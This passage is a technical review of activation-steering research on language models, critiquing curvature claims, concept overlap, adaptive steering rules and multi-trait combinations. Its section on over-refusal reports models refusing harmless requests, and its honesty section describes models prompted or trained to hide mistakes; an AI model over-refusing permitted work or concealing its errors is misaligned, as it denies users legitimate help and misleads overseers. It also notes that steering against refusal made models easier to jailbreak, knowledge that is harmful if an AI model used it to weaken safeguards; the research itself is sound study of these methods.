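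Changing $\kappa$ also changes the size of the sphere. The radius is 200 times smaller at $\kappa = 20$ than at $\kappa = 0.1$, but the test used the same range of steering strengths for both. A push that is modest on the large sphere carries a point far beyond the small one, and this would happen with any small cluster of points, curved or flat. Curveball also had an advantage in this test because it mapped points back to ordinary space by taking a weighted average of the training points. Such an average can't leave the region that the training points surround, however large $\alpha$ is, so the design largely guaranteed that Curveball would stay near the data.

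### Can a learned distance establish curvature?

Raval and colleagues also claim to show directly that real activations are curved. They trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into a few numbers, called latent coordinates, and then rebuild it. For 500 random pairs of activations per dataset, they computed a distortion ratio:

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{geodesic}}}{d_{\text{straight}}}$$

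The ratio divides the length of the shortest path between two points along the surface the autoencoders learned by the straight-line distance between them. On a flat surface it should be 1. For self-awareness, wealth-seeking, corrigibility and power-seeking, it consistently differed from 1, by amounts that depended on the concept, and the researchers conclude that the activation spaces aren't linear.

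This conclusion doesn't follow, because the two distances are in different units. The researchers measure the geodesic in activation space but the straight line in latent coordinates. If the autoencoder rebuilds activations as $5z$ times a fixed direction, where $z$ is a single latent number, all the activations lie on a straight line. Yet between $z = 0$ and $z = 1$ the geodesic has length 5 and the latent distance is 1, so $R = 5$. If the autoencoder uses $z^3$ instead, $R$ is 1 between 0 and 1 but 7 between 1 and 2, even though the activations still lie on the same straight line.

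The ratio responds to curvature, since it rose with $\kappa$ on the artificial spheres, but it could differ between concepts for other reasons. Training pushes the latent coordinates towards a standard range, so a dataset with more widely spread activations will tend to have a higher ratio. The method also lengthens paths through regions where the autoencoders disagree, which can reflect a shortage of data.

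Measuring both distances in activation space would give them the same units. On the weekday circle, the arc from Monday to Thursday is 1.38 times as long as the straight line, while the arc from Monday to Tuesday is only 1.03 times as long. A useful control would run the whole procedure on artificial activations with the same averages and variances but no curvature. Any excess over that baseline would be stronger evidence of curvature.

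The distance that Oozeer and colleagues learned from outputs can't establish curvature either. Under this measure, two activations are far apart if they lead to different answers, so the softmax at the model's output is enough to bend the shortest paths, even if the activations lie on a flat surface. A bent path may still be better for steering. Oozeer and colleagues say that they don't claim a true smooth surface exists, only that a useful approximation can be learned.

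### Beyond the last known value

The paths between days, ages and means all start and end at values the researchers had measured, but steering at high strength goes past the measured endpoint. In the formula for the straight path, $t = 1$ is the average activation for the target, so doubling the strength extends the path to $t = 2$, where there is no average to compare with.

Curved steering offers little guidance beyond the range of the examples. The curve for ages ends at 100 because the researchers had no prompts with higher answers. This kind of spline has no bend at its ends and is usually extended in a straight line, so past the last known value, curved steering would again add a fixed vector, though a different one. A researcher could instead stop at the end of the curve, which might well keep the text coherent but would limit a trait to the strongest level in the examples.

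A collapse at high strength isn't a sign of curvature either, because a large enough $\alpha$ would carry the activation past every natural example even if the trait lay along a perfectly straight line. *Activation Flow* (2026) cites a result by Mishra and colleagues that steering moves activations to points that almost surely no prompt produces. This result doesn't explain the collapse, since it applies to weak steering as well as strong. The set of possible prompts is countable, so almost every point in activation space is one that no prompt produces, including points a tiny step away from a natural activation. The effect on the text depends on how far the activation has moved and how the later layers respond.

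The direction that strengthens a concept can also change partway along the concept's scale. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a case in MolmoBot, a model that controls a robot arm. The model represents a single quantity, distance to the target object, along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for 15 to 70 centimetres and one for the last 15 centimetres. Removing the long-range directions from the activations made only the long distances unreadable. A vector estimated between 60 and 30 centimetres would point along the long-range direction, so adding more of it would probably do little to bring the gripper from 10 centimetres to 5.

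Nobody has shown that honesty or sycophancy has separate directions for its moderate and extreme forms. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion among the concepts they have not tested their method on. But if a trait did have separate directions, a vector from moderate examples would miss the extreme form at any strength, and so would a curve fitted to the same examples.

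## Overlapping concepts and steering that adapts to the prompt

Steering can have uneven effects even if every concept lies along a straight line. If the directions of two concepts overlap, changing one concept also changes the other, and the unwanted change grows with steering strength.

### Interference at high strength

Suppose a model represents warmth along $u$ and informality along $w$, both of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.3. Adding $\alpha u$ raises the projection onto $u$ by $\alpha$ and the projection onto $w$ by $0.3\alpha$. Suppose also that a later neuron outputs the projection onto $w$ minus 1 when that is positive, and zero otherwise. For a prompt that starts at zero on $w$:

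| $\alpha$ | Change along $u$ | Change along $w$ | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

The unwanted change is always 30% of the intended one, but it has no effect on the neuron until $\alpha$ passes 3.3. A model that filters out weak interference in this way would show no side effect at low strength and a growing one at high strength. The threshold also depends on the prompt. For a slightly informal prompt that starts at 0.8 on $w$, it is $\alpha = 0.67$.

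Better training examples wouldn't help here, because the vector already points exactly along the concept. But a researcher who knows $w$ can steer with $u - 0.3w$, which leaves the projection onto $w$ unchanged and still moves the activation 0.91 units along $u$ for each unit of strength.

If a model has more independent concepts than dimensions, no inner product can make all of their directions perpendicular. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. The causal inner product of Park and colleagues requires perpendicular directions for independent concepts, so it can't exist for such a model.

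This argument proves that some overlap must exist, but not that it is large enough to matter. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.016, so steering at $\alpha = 10$ would shift each unrelated concept by only about 0.16. Small shifts in many concepts could still add up. With 100,000 random concept directions, the sum of the squared unwanted shifts is about 24 times the square of the intended shift.

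### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Gao and colleagues presented their hypothesis at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning to explain why the same steering vector works on some prompts and fails on others. They keep the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction but drop the requirement that independent concepts have perpendicular directions.

For each prompt, the axis of the cylinder is the difference between the activation for a fluent answer that expresses the target concept and the activation for the original answer. The paper assumes that this difference vector is a weighted sum of concept directions. In two dimensions, for example, the target concept might contribute $(2, 1)$ and other concepts $(1, -1)$, which gives a difference vector of $(3, 0)$. The parts perpendicular to the axis, 1 and −1, cancel. This always happens because the contributions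 add up to the difference vector, which lies along the axis.

A steering vector averaged over many prompts won't point exactly along the axis of any one prompt. In the example, $(3, 0.5)$ and $(3, -0.5)$ make the same angle with the axis, but $(3, 0.5)$ deviates towards the target concept, while $(3, -0.5)$ deviates towards the other concepts and may delay or suppress the target.

In a real model, the deviation has thousands of dimensions. Gao and colleagues reduce these to a normal plane, which is perpendicular to the axis. One direction in the plane is the perpendicular part of the target concept, and the other is the main direction of variation among the perpendicular parts of the remaining concepts. The deviation's angle within this plane determines its effect. A sensitive sector is a range of angles in which the deviation helps produce the concept.

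According to the hypothesis, researchers can predict the size of the deviation from the steering vector and the prompt's difference vector, but they can't predict the sector. They could then measure average steerability, but the result for any single prompt would remain uncertain. Gao and colleagues attribute this uncertainty to there being more concepts than dimensions, which allows different mixtures of concepts to produce the same difference vector. In the example, a third concept with direction $(1, 0)$ could produce $(3, 0)$ by itself.

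Their proof that the sector is unpredictable has a gap. It compares a mixture in which the target's perpendicular part is larger than that of the other concepts with one in which it is smaller. Neither mixture can occur, because the perpendicular parts must cancel exactly. If the target has a fixed direction and contributes positively, the helpful deviations are those that point the same way as its perpendicular part, so anyone who knew the target's direction could work them out.

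The claim about size also needs a qualification, because we can measure only the length of the whole deviation, and most of that deviation may lie outside the plane.

### Tests on 100 concepts

Gao and colleagues looked for the cylinder by optimising steering vectors for individual prompts in Gemma 2B, with 20 limits on vector length. The three main directions of variation among the vectors for a prompt accounted for 79%, 12% and 4% of the total variation on average, over 2,451 prompts and 99 concepts. They used these directions as the axis and the plane. However, every optimisation started from a multiple of the same difference vector, so the starting points lie on a single line and the procedure itself favours one dominant direction.

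They then measured the loss, which is low when the model is likely to produce the target text, at many points around each cylinder:

| Range of the average loss | Optimised cylinder | Random cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| Along the axis | 6.05 | 1.59 |
| Across angles in the plane | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The angle matters more in the optimised plane than in a random one, but its effect is only about a twelfth that of moving along the axis. Almost any smooth loss would also produce sectors, because any slope within the plane makes one side lower than the other. Directions taken from an optimisation will usually show a steeper slope than random ones, whether or not concepts overlap.

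The main tests used 100 concepts from AxBench in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. A language model labelled each answer as normal, related to the concept or corrupted, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 94% of 102 answers. Gao and colleagues split each steering vector into a part along the prompt's axis and a perpendicular part, then shrank the perpendicular part in steps. Keeping more of the perpendicular part lowered both the strength at which the concept appeared and the strength at which the answers broke down. Removing it completely gave the most stable answers.

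The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but so does a simpler account in which the averaged vector is correct and each prompt's difference vector is noisy. Braun's measurements in Llama 2 correspond to cosines of about 0.25 to 0.5 between individual difference vectors and their average. Keeping only the part of the average that lies along one prompt's difference vector multiplies the movement in the average direction by the square of the cosine, which is between a sixteenth and a quarter. The concept would then appear at a higher steering strength, and the shorter vector would do less damage.

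Gao and colleagues tested whether similar difference vectors imply similar sectors by comparing pairs of prompts for the same concept. If they do, the concept should appear at similar steering strengths in prompts with similar vectors, but the researchers found no meaningful correlation ($r = -0.034$). This fits the hypothesis, but two prompts with the same geometry could still respond at different strengths if the concept's starting probability differs between them. The researchers found the same patterns in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework that can't be verified directly.

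### Separating overlap from curvature and a bad vector

None of these tests compares the cylinder with a curved representation, because each uses only two versions of a text, with the concept and without it. Other observations would separate the explanations better:

| Observation | Overlapping straight directions | Curved representation | Badly estimated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps between successive levels of the concept, in texts matched for everything else | Parallel | Change direction | Parallel |
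| Side effect after estimating the vector from better-matched examples | Remains | Remains | Shrinks |
| Effect of steering the other concept with a clean vector of its own | Changes the target concept too | No general prediction | Leaves the target concept alone |

The test in the last row works because overlap is symmetrical. If adding the warmth vector raises informality by 0.3 per unit, adding the informality vector should raise warmth by the same amount at the steered layer. A confound in the warmth examples gives no reason to expect this symmetry. More than one explanation may apply to the same vector, so a researcher would need all three observations.

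Whichever explanation is right, a fixed vector may be too strong for one prompt and too weak for another. Several methods therefore let the change depend on the activation.

### Changes that depend linearly on the activation

The most direct extension of the steering equation adds a matrix:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(A h + b)$$

If $A$ is zero, $b$ is an ordinary steering vector. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a full matrix has 16.8 million entries, far more than a few hundred examples can determine. A low-rank matrix is a cheaper option. With rank 1 and no offset, the rule becomes

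$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(c \cdot h)\,v$$

which needs only 8,192 numbers. The vector $c$ determines how strongly to steer, and $v$ determines the direction. If $c$ detects medical questions, for example, the push is large on those questions and close to zero elsewhere.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) studies where in a layer to compute such a linear change. A rule that uses only the output of the feed-forward network can miss information that is still in the residual stream. In the extreme case, that output is always zero and the rule can't distinguish one prompt from another.

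*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) instead scales selected coordinates, $h_i \leftarrow (1 + \gamma_i)\,h_i$, with larger factors for coordinates that better separate the positive and negative examples. This avoids adding the same amount to activations of very different sizes, but it can't change a coordinate that is zero.

Another family, which *Steering by Influence* (2026) builds on, fits a map that carries the distribution of negative examples onto that of the positive ones. For a single coordinate with means $\mu_-$ and $\mu_+$ and standard deviations $s_-$ and $s_+$, such a map is

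$$h_i \leftarrow \mu_+ + \frac{s_+}{s_-}\,(h_i - \mu_-)$$

Suppose the negative examples have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the positive ones have mean 4 and standard deviation 1. Matching both the mean and the standard deviation turns values of −2, 0 and 2 into 3, 4 and 5. A fixed vector would turn them into 2, 4 and 6, which leaves the standard deviation at 2 instead of 1. *IDEEA* (2026) handles differences between prompts with several vectors instead of a matrix. It groups the positive and negative activations into clusters, pairs the clusters, and can steer each new activation with the vector from the nearest cluster.

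All of these rules can be fitted to ordinary positive and negative examples, but confounds in those examples affect the resulting rules. Torop and colleagues repeated their experiment on inverted vectors, this time using maps between distributions. Correcting for the inversion again improved the results, so replacing a fixed vector with a linear map doesn't remove that problem.

### Rotation at constant length

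Rotation turns an activation towards the concept direction $d$ until it reaches a chosen cosine similarity $c$, without changing its length:

$$h \leftarrow \|h\| \left( c\,d + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\;\frac{h_\perp}{\|h_\perp\|} \right)$$

where $h_\perp$ is the part of $h$ perpendicular to $d$. Plain addition turns a short activation further than a long one, whereas rotation with $c = 0.5$ gives both a cosine of 0.5. Rotation needs no extra data.

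For any single activation, adding the steering vector at some strength gives the same direction as rotating the activation, and normalisation then removes the difference in length. Rotation therefore helps mainly because one setting has the same geometric effect on every token. It does not correct a steering direction that is wrong or that overlaps with other concepts.

Some methods rotate only the part of the activation that lies in a fixed plane. If that part has a fifth of the activation's length, no rotation can raise the activation's cosine with the concept above 0.2. This may explain a result in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which steered models away from refusing requests and measured their accuracy on six general benchmarks. In Gemma 2 9B, fixed-plane rotation preserved accuracy but succeeded on fewer than 10% of requests.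 Plain addition succeeded on 30 to 40%, but accuracy fell by 10 to 20%.

### Strength that falls when the concept is present

A fixed vector pushes every token equally, including those that already express the concept. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steer only the tokens whose projection $\rho$ onto the concept direction $\hat v$ is below a threshold $m$. They take the threshold from the logistic regression that also provides the direction. One rule moves these tokens to a target $s$ within the range of the positive examples, and the other reflects them across the threshold:

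$$\text{target: } h \leftarrow h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v, \qquad \text{mirror: } h \leftarrow h + 2\alpha\,(m - \rho)\,\hat v \qquad \text{if } \rho < m$$

With $m = 4$, $s = 8$ and $\alpha = 1$, compared with a fixed push of 5, the projections become:

| Before steering | Fixed vector | Target rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 3.9 | 8.9 | 8 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 11 | 6 | 6 |

Neither adaptive rule changes the last token. The target rule treats tokens just below and just above the threshold very differently, and the mirror rule can reverse the order of tokens below the threshold.

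Herbster and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts that told them to hide their mistakes or to dismiss people's feelings. They steered the models towards honesty or compassion, using vectors from 50 training scenarios or prompts for each trait. They tuned all three methods by the same rule, choosing the settings with the highest trait score that kept coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. In Llama, all three raised honesty to between 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence between 87 and 89.

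The methods differed more in their side effects. In Llama, the fixed vector lowered scores on three general benchmarks and caused the most repetition in long conversations, while the mirror rule did best on both counts. The target rule also harmed general ability when steering Llama towards honesty. Many neutral tokens fell below or near the honesty threshold, and this rule moves every token below the threshold to the target, whereas the mirror rule barely moves a token just below the threshold. A threshold that separates honest from dishonest answers may therefore be a poor way to decide which tokens to steer in text where honesty isn't at issue.

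The honesty vector also worked on a version of Llama that further training had made less honest. That training had lowered the model's score on the MASK honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%, and the two adaptive rules raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%. Herbster and colleagues conclude that the training did not rotate the honesty direction. The result does not fully support that conclusion, because a vector can still steer well after the direction has rotated somewhat.

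### Gates for unfamiliar prompts

A dishonest answer and an arithmetic problem can both have a low projection onto the steering vector. A gate addresses this by reducing or switching off steering when a prompt is unlike the examples used to build the vector. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRAS, a method that combines a gate with rotation and adaptive strength.

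COBRAS turns an activation in $K$ small steps. At each step, it computes a direction that leads towards nearby positive examples and away from nearby negative ones. To weight the examples, it solves an optimal-transport problem, which matches the negative set to the positive set at low total cost. The angle of each step is

$$\Delta = \frac{T}{K}\; s \; g \; \theta_0, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2\kappa \cos\theta_0}}, \qquad g = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{1 - r}{1 - p}\right\}$$

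where $T$ sets the overall strength and $\theta_0$ is the starting angle between the activation and the difference in means. The factor $s$ falls as the activation becomes more aligned with the concept. With $\kappa = 5$, it is 0.88 at a cosine of −0.2 and 0.12 at a cosine of 0.2. The gate $g$ depends on $r$, the share of familiar reference prompts that lie closer to the training examples than the current prompt does. With $p = 0.9$, steering has full strength up to $r = 0.9$, half strength at 0.95 and none at 1. COBRAS computes the gate once, at the end of the prompt, and keeps it for the whole answer.

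Dalili and colleagues compared COBRAS with seven other steering methods on four models. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions:

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 45.1% | 97.6% | 43.0% |
| Fixed difference-in-means vector | 68.1% | 92.6% | 61.0% |
| SphericalSteer (rotation) | 86.9% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
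| COBRAS | 82.8% | 84.9% | 68.1% |

COBRAS had the highest combined score in all four models, though its lead over the best alternative was sometimes close to one point. Every method in the table made answers more truthful and less informative, since a model can avoid false statements by saying less. The paper's main text doesn't explain how the researchers chose the steering strengths for the competing methods, so some of the lead may come from better tuning of COBRAS.

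To separate the effect of the gate from the rest of COBRAS, Dalili and colleagues added the same simple gate, based on the distance to the nearest negative examples, to four methods, including the fixed vector. All four then kept nearly all of their unsteered accuracy on general knowledge and school mathematics. However, their TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points, and COBRAS's lead over SphericalSteer shrank from 4.6 points to 1.9. Most of the protection for unrelated tasks therefore seems to come from the gate, not the more elaborate steering direction.

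The gate in COBRAS needs a set of reference prompts to define what is familiar. With $p = 0.9$, it weakens steering on about a tenth of familiar prompts by design. It also switches steering off on unfamiliar prompts, whether or not they need steering.

### Choosing the least disturbing change

If overlap causes the side effects, another option is to look for the change that reaches the target while disturbing other concepts as little as possible. Nguyen and colleagues measure the disturbance caused by a change $\Delta$ as $\Delta^{\top} \Sigma\, \Delta$, where the matrix $\Sigma$ specifies how costly each direction is. If the only other requirement is that the projection onto $d$ rises by $a$, the best change has a simple formula:

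$$\Delta = a\,\frac{\Sigma^{-1} d}{d^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} d}$$

In the warmth and informality example, suppose a change along $w$ is penalized ten times as heavily as an equal change perpendicular to it. The formula then reduces the unwanted change per unit of intended change from 0.3 to about 0.03 and lengthens the vector by only 4%. The resulting vector has the same form as the intervention vector Park and colleagues derived, which is a concept's vector multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix.

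Nguyen and colleagues also keep the activation's length constant, which rules out a simple formula. Their method, COAST, starts from the rotated activation and takes small steps that reduce the disturbance:

$$h \leftarrow \underset{x}{\arg\min}\; (x - h)^{\top} \Sigma\, (x - h) \qquad \text{with } \|x\| = 1 \text{ and } d \cdot x = c$$

Here $h$ and $d$ have length 1, and COAST restores the original length afterwards. If all directions are penalized equally, ordinary rotation is the best solution.

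No one has a complete list of concepts, so $\Sigma$ is estimated as the average of $h h^{\top}$ over activations on general text. This puts a larger penalty on changes along directions in which activations are usually large. But later layers may respond strongly to a small change along a direction in which activations are usually small. Avoiding the common directions could also push the activation further from anything the model normally produces.

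COAST did better than plain addition, with up to 20% higher accuracy at the same rate of success. This comparison is less sensitive to tuning because it covers a range of strengths. But most of the improvement seems to come from rotation. Averaged over the same range of angles, the two methods performed almost identically:

| Model | Success, rotation | Success, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
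|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

The benchmarks had only 100 questions each, so these differences in accuracy are too small to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues also report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between their measure of disturbance and accuracy. Steering strength could explain most of this correlation, since stronger steering increases the disturbance and lowers accuracy. A better test would compare changes of equal strength that differ in predicted disturbance.

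### Over-refusal

A researcher who knows which other concept to protect does not need to estimate the side effects of steering in every direction. Models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes also refuse harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as a question about making a prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé compared five ways of reducing this over-refusal without weakening justified refusals.

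One of them, partial orthogonalisation, removes the overlap directly. It computes a vector $f$ for false refusal and a vector $t$ for true refusal, and takes the part of $f$ that is perpendicular to $t$. It then removes this direction from the activations:

$$w = f - (f \cdot \hat t)\,\hat t, \qquad h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

where the hats mark vectors scaled to length 1. This needs harmful requests as well as the two kinds of harmless ones. The other four methods also received examples of justified refusals, and Goyal and Daumé applied the same selection rule to all five. It favoured settings with the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering changed the scores as follows:

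| Method | Harmless requests answered, same dataset | Harmless requests answered, new dataset | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (score) | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Difference in means | +0.08 | +0.15 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Linear probe | +0.10 | +0.32 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Vector optimised on answers | +0.04 | −0.21 | −0.08 | +0.01 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
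| Partial orthogonalisation | +0.09 | +0.57 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

Across the four models tested, partial orthogonalisation changed safety by between −0.03 and +0.05, compared with −0.08 to +0.04 for the difference in means. Partial orthogonalisation also removes a direction while the other methods add one, so orthogonalisation alone may not explain the better result. All five methods made the models more vulnerable to adversarial prompts designed to get around refusals, so a method can preserve a concept on ordinary examples without preserving it elsewhere.

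### Steering several traits at once

Vectors for several traits interfere with each other when added together. If two trait directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding one unit of each moves the activation 1.3 units along each direction, compared with 0.7 units if the cosine similarity is −0.3.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested combinations of up to four writing traits, such as formal tone, similes and rhetorical questions. They either added the vectors or averaged them:

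$$h \leftarrow h + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \alpha_k v_k \qquad \text{or} \qquad h \leftarrow h + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{v_k}{\|v_k\|}$$

In one version of addition, they first removed the overlap between the vectors. In another, they added each vector at a different layer. They also averaged the vectors at their individually tuned strengths. With two traits, the average trait score fell in every case, compared with steering for one trait at a time:

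| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B, change in trait score | Qwen, coherence | Llama 3.1 8B, change in trait score | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove overlap, then add | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average at tuned strengths | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal lengths, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal lengths, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

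Overlap between the two vectors doesn't seem to be the main problem, because removing it still left many answers incoherent. The length of the combined vector is a likelier cause. Subbiah and colleagues had tuned each vector for the strongest trait expression that kept coherence at 75 or above, so many were probably already near that limit. Adding two perpendicular vectors of equal length gives one that is 1.4 times as long, and adding four gives one that is twice as long.

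Averaging has the opposite problem, because each trait gets half its strength when there are two traits and a quarter when there are four. This would explain why, with vectors of equal length, coherence improved but trait expression declined as the researchers added traits. With four traits, most methods scored zero or below for trait expression on a scale from −2 to 2.

The comparison between methods is also uneven. Subbiah and colleagues tuned the layer and strength of each individual vector, but set the shared strength for equal-length averaging to twice the typical vector length without tuning it. They didn't retune either kind of strength for each combination. Adjusting the total strength until every method reached the same coherence would show how much trait expression is lost to interference and how much to steering that is too strong or too weak.
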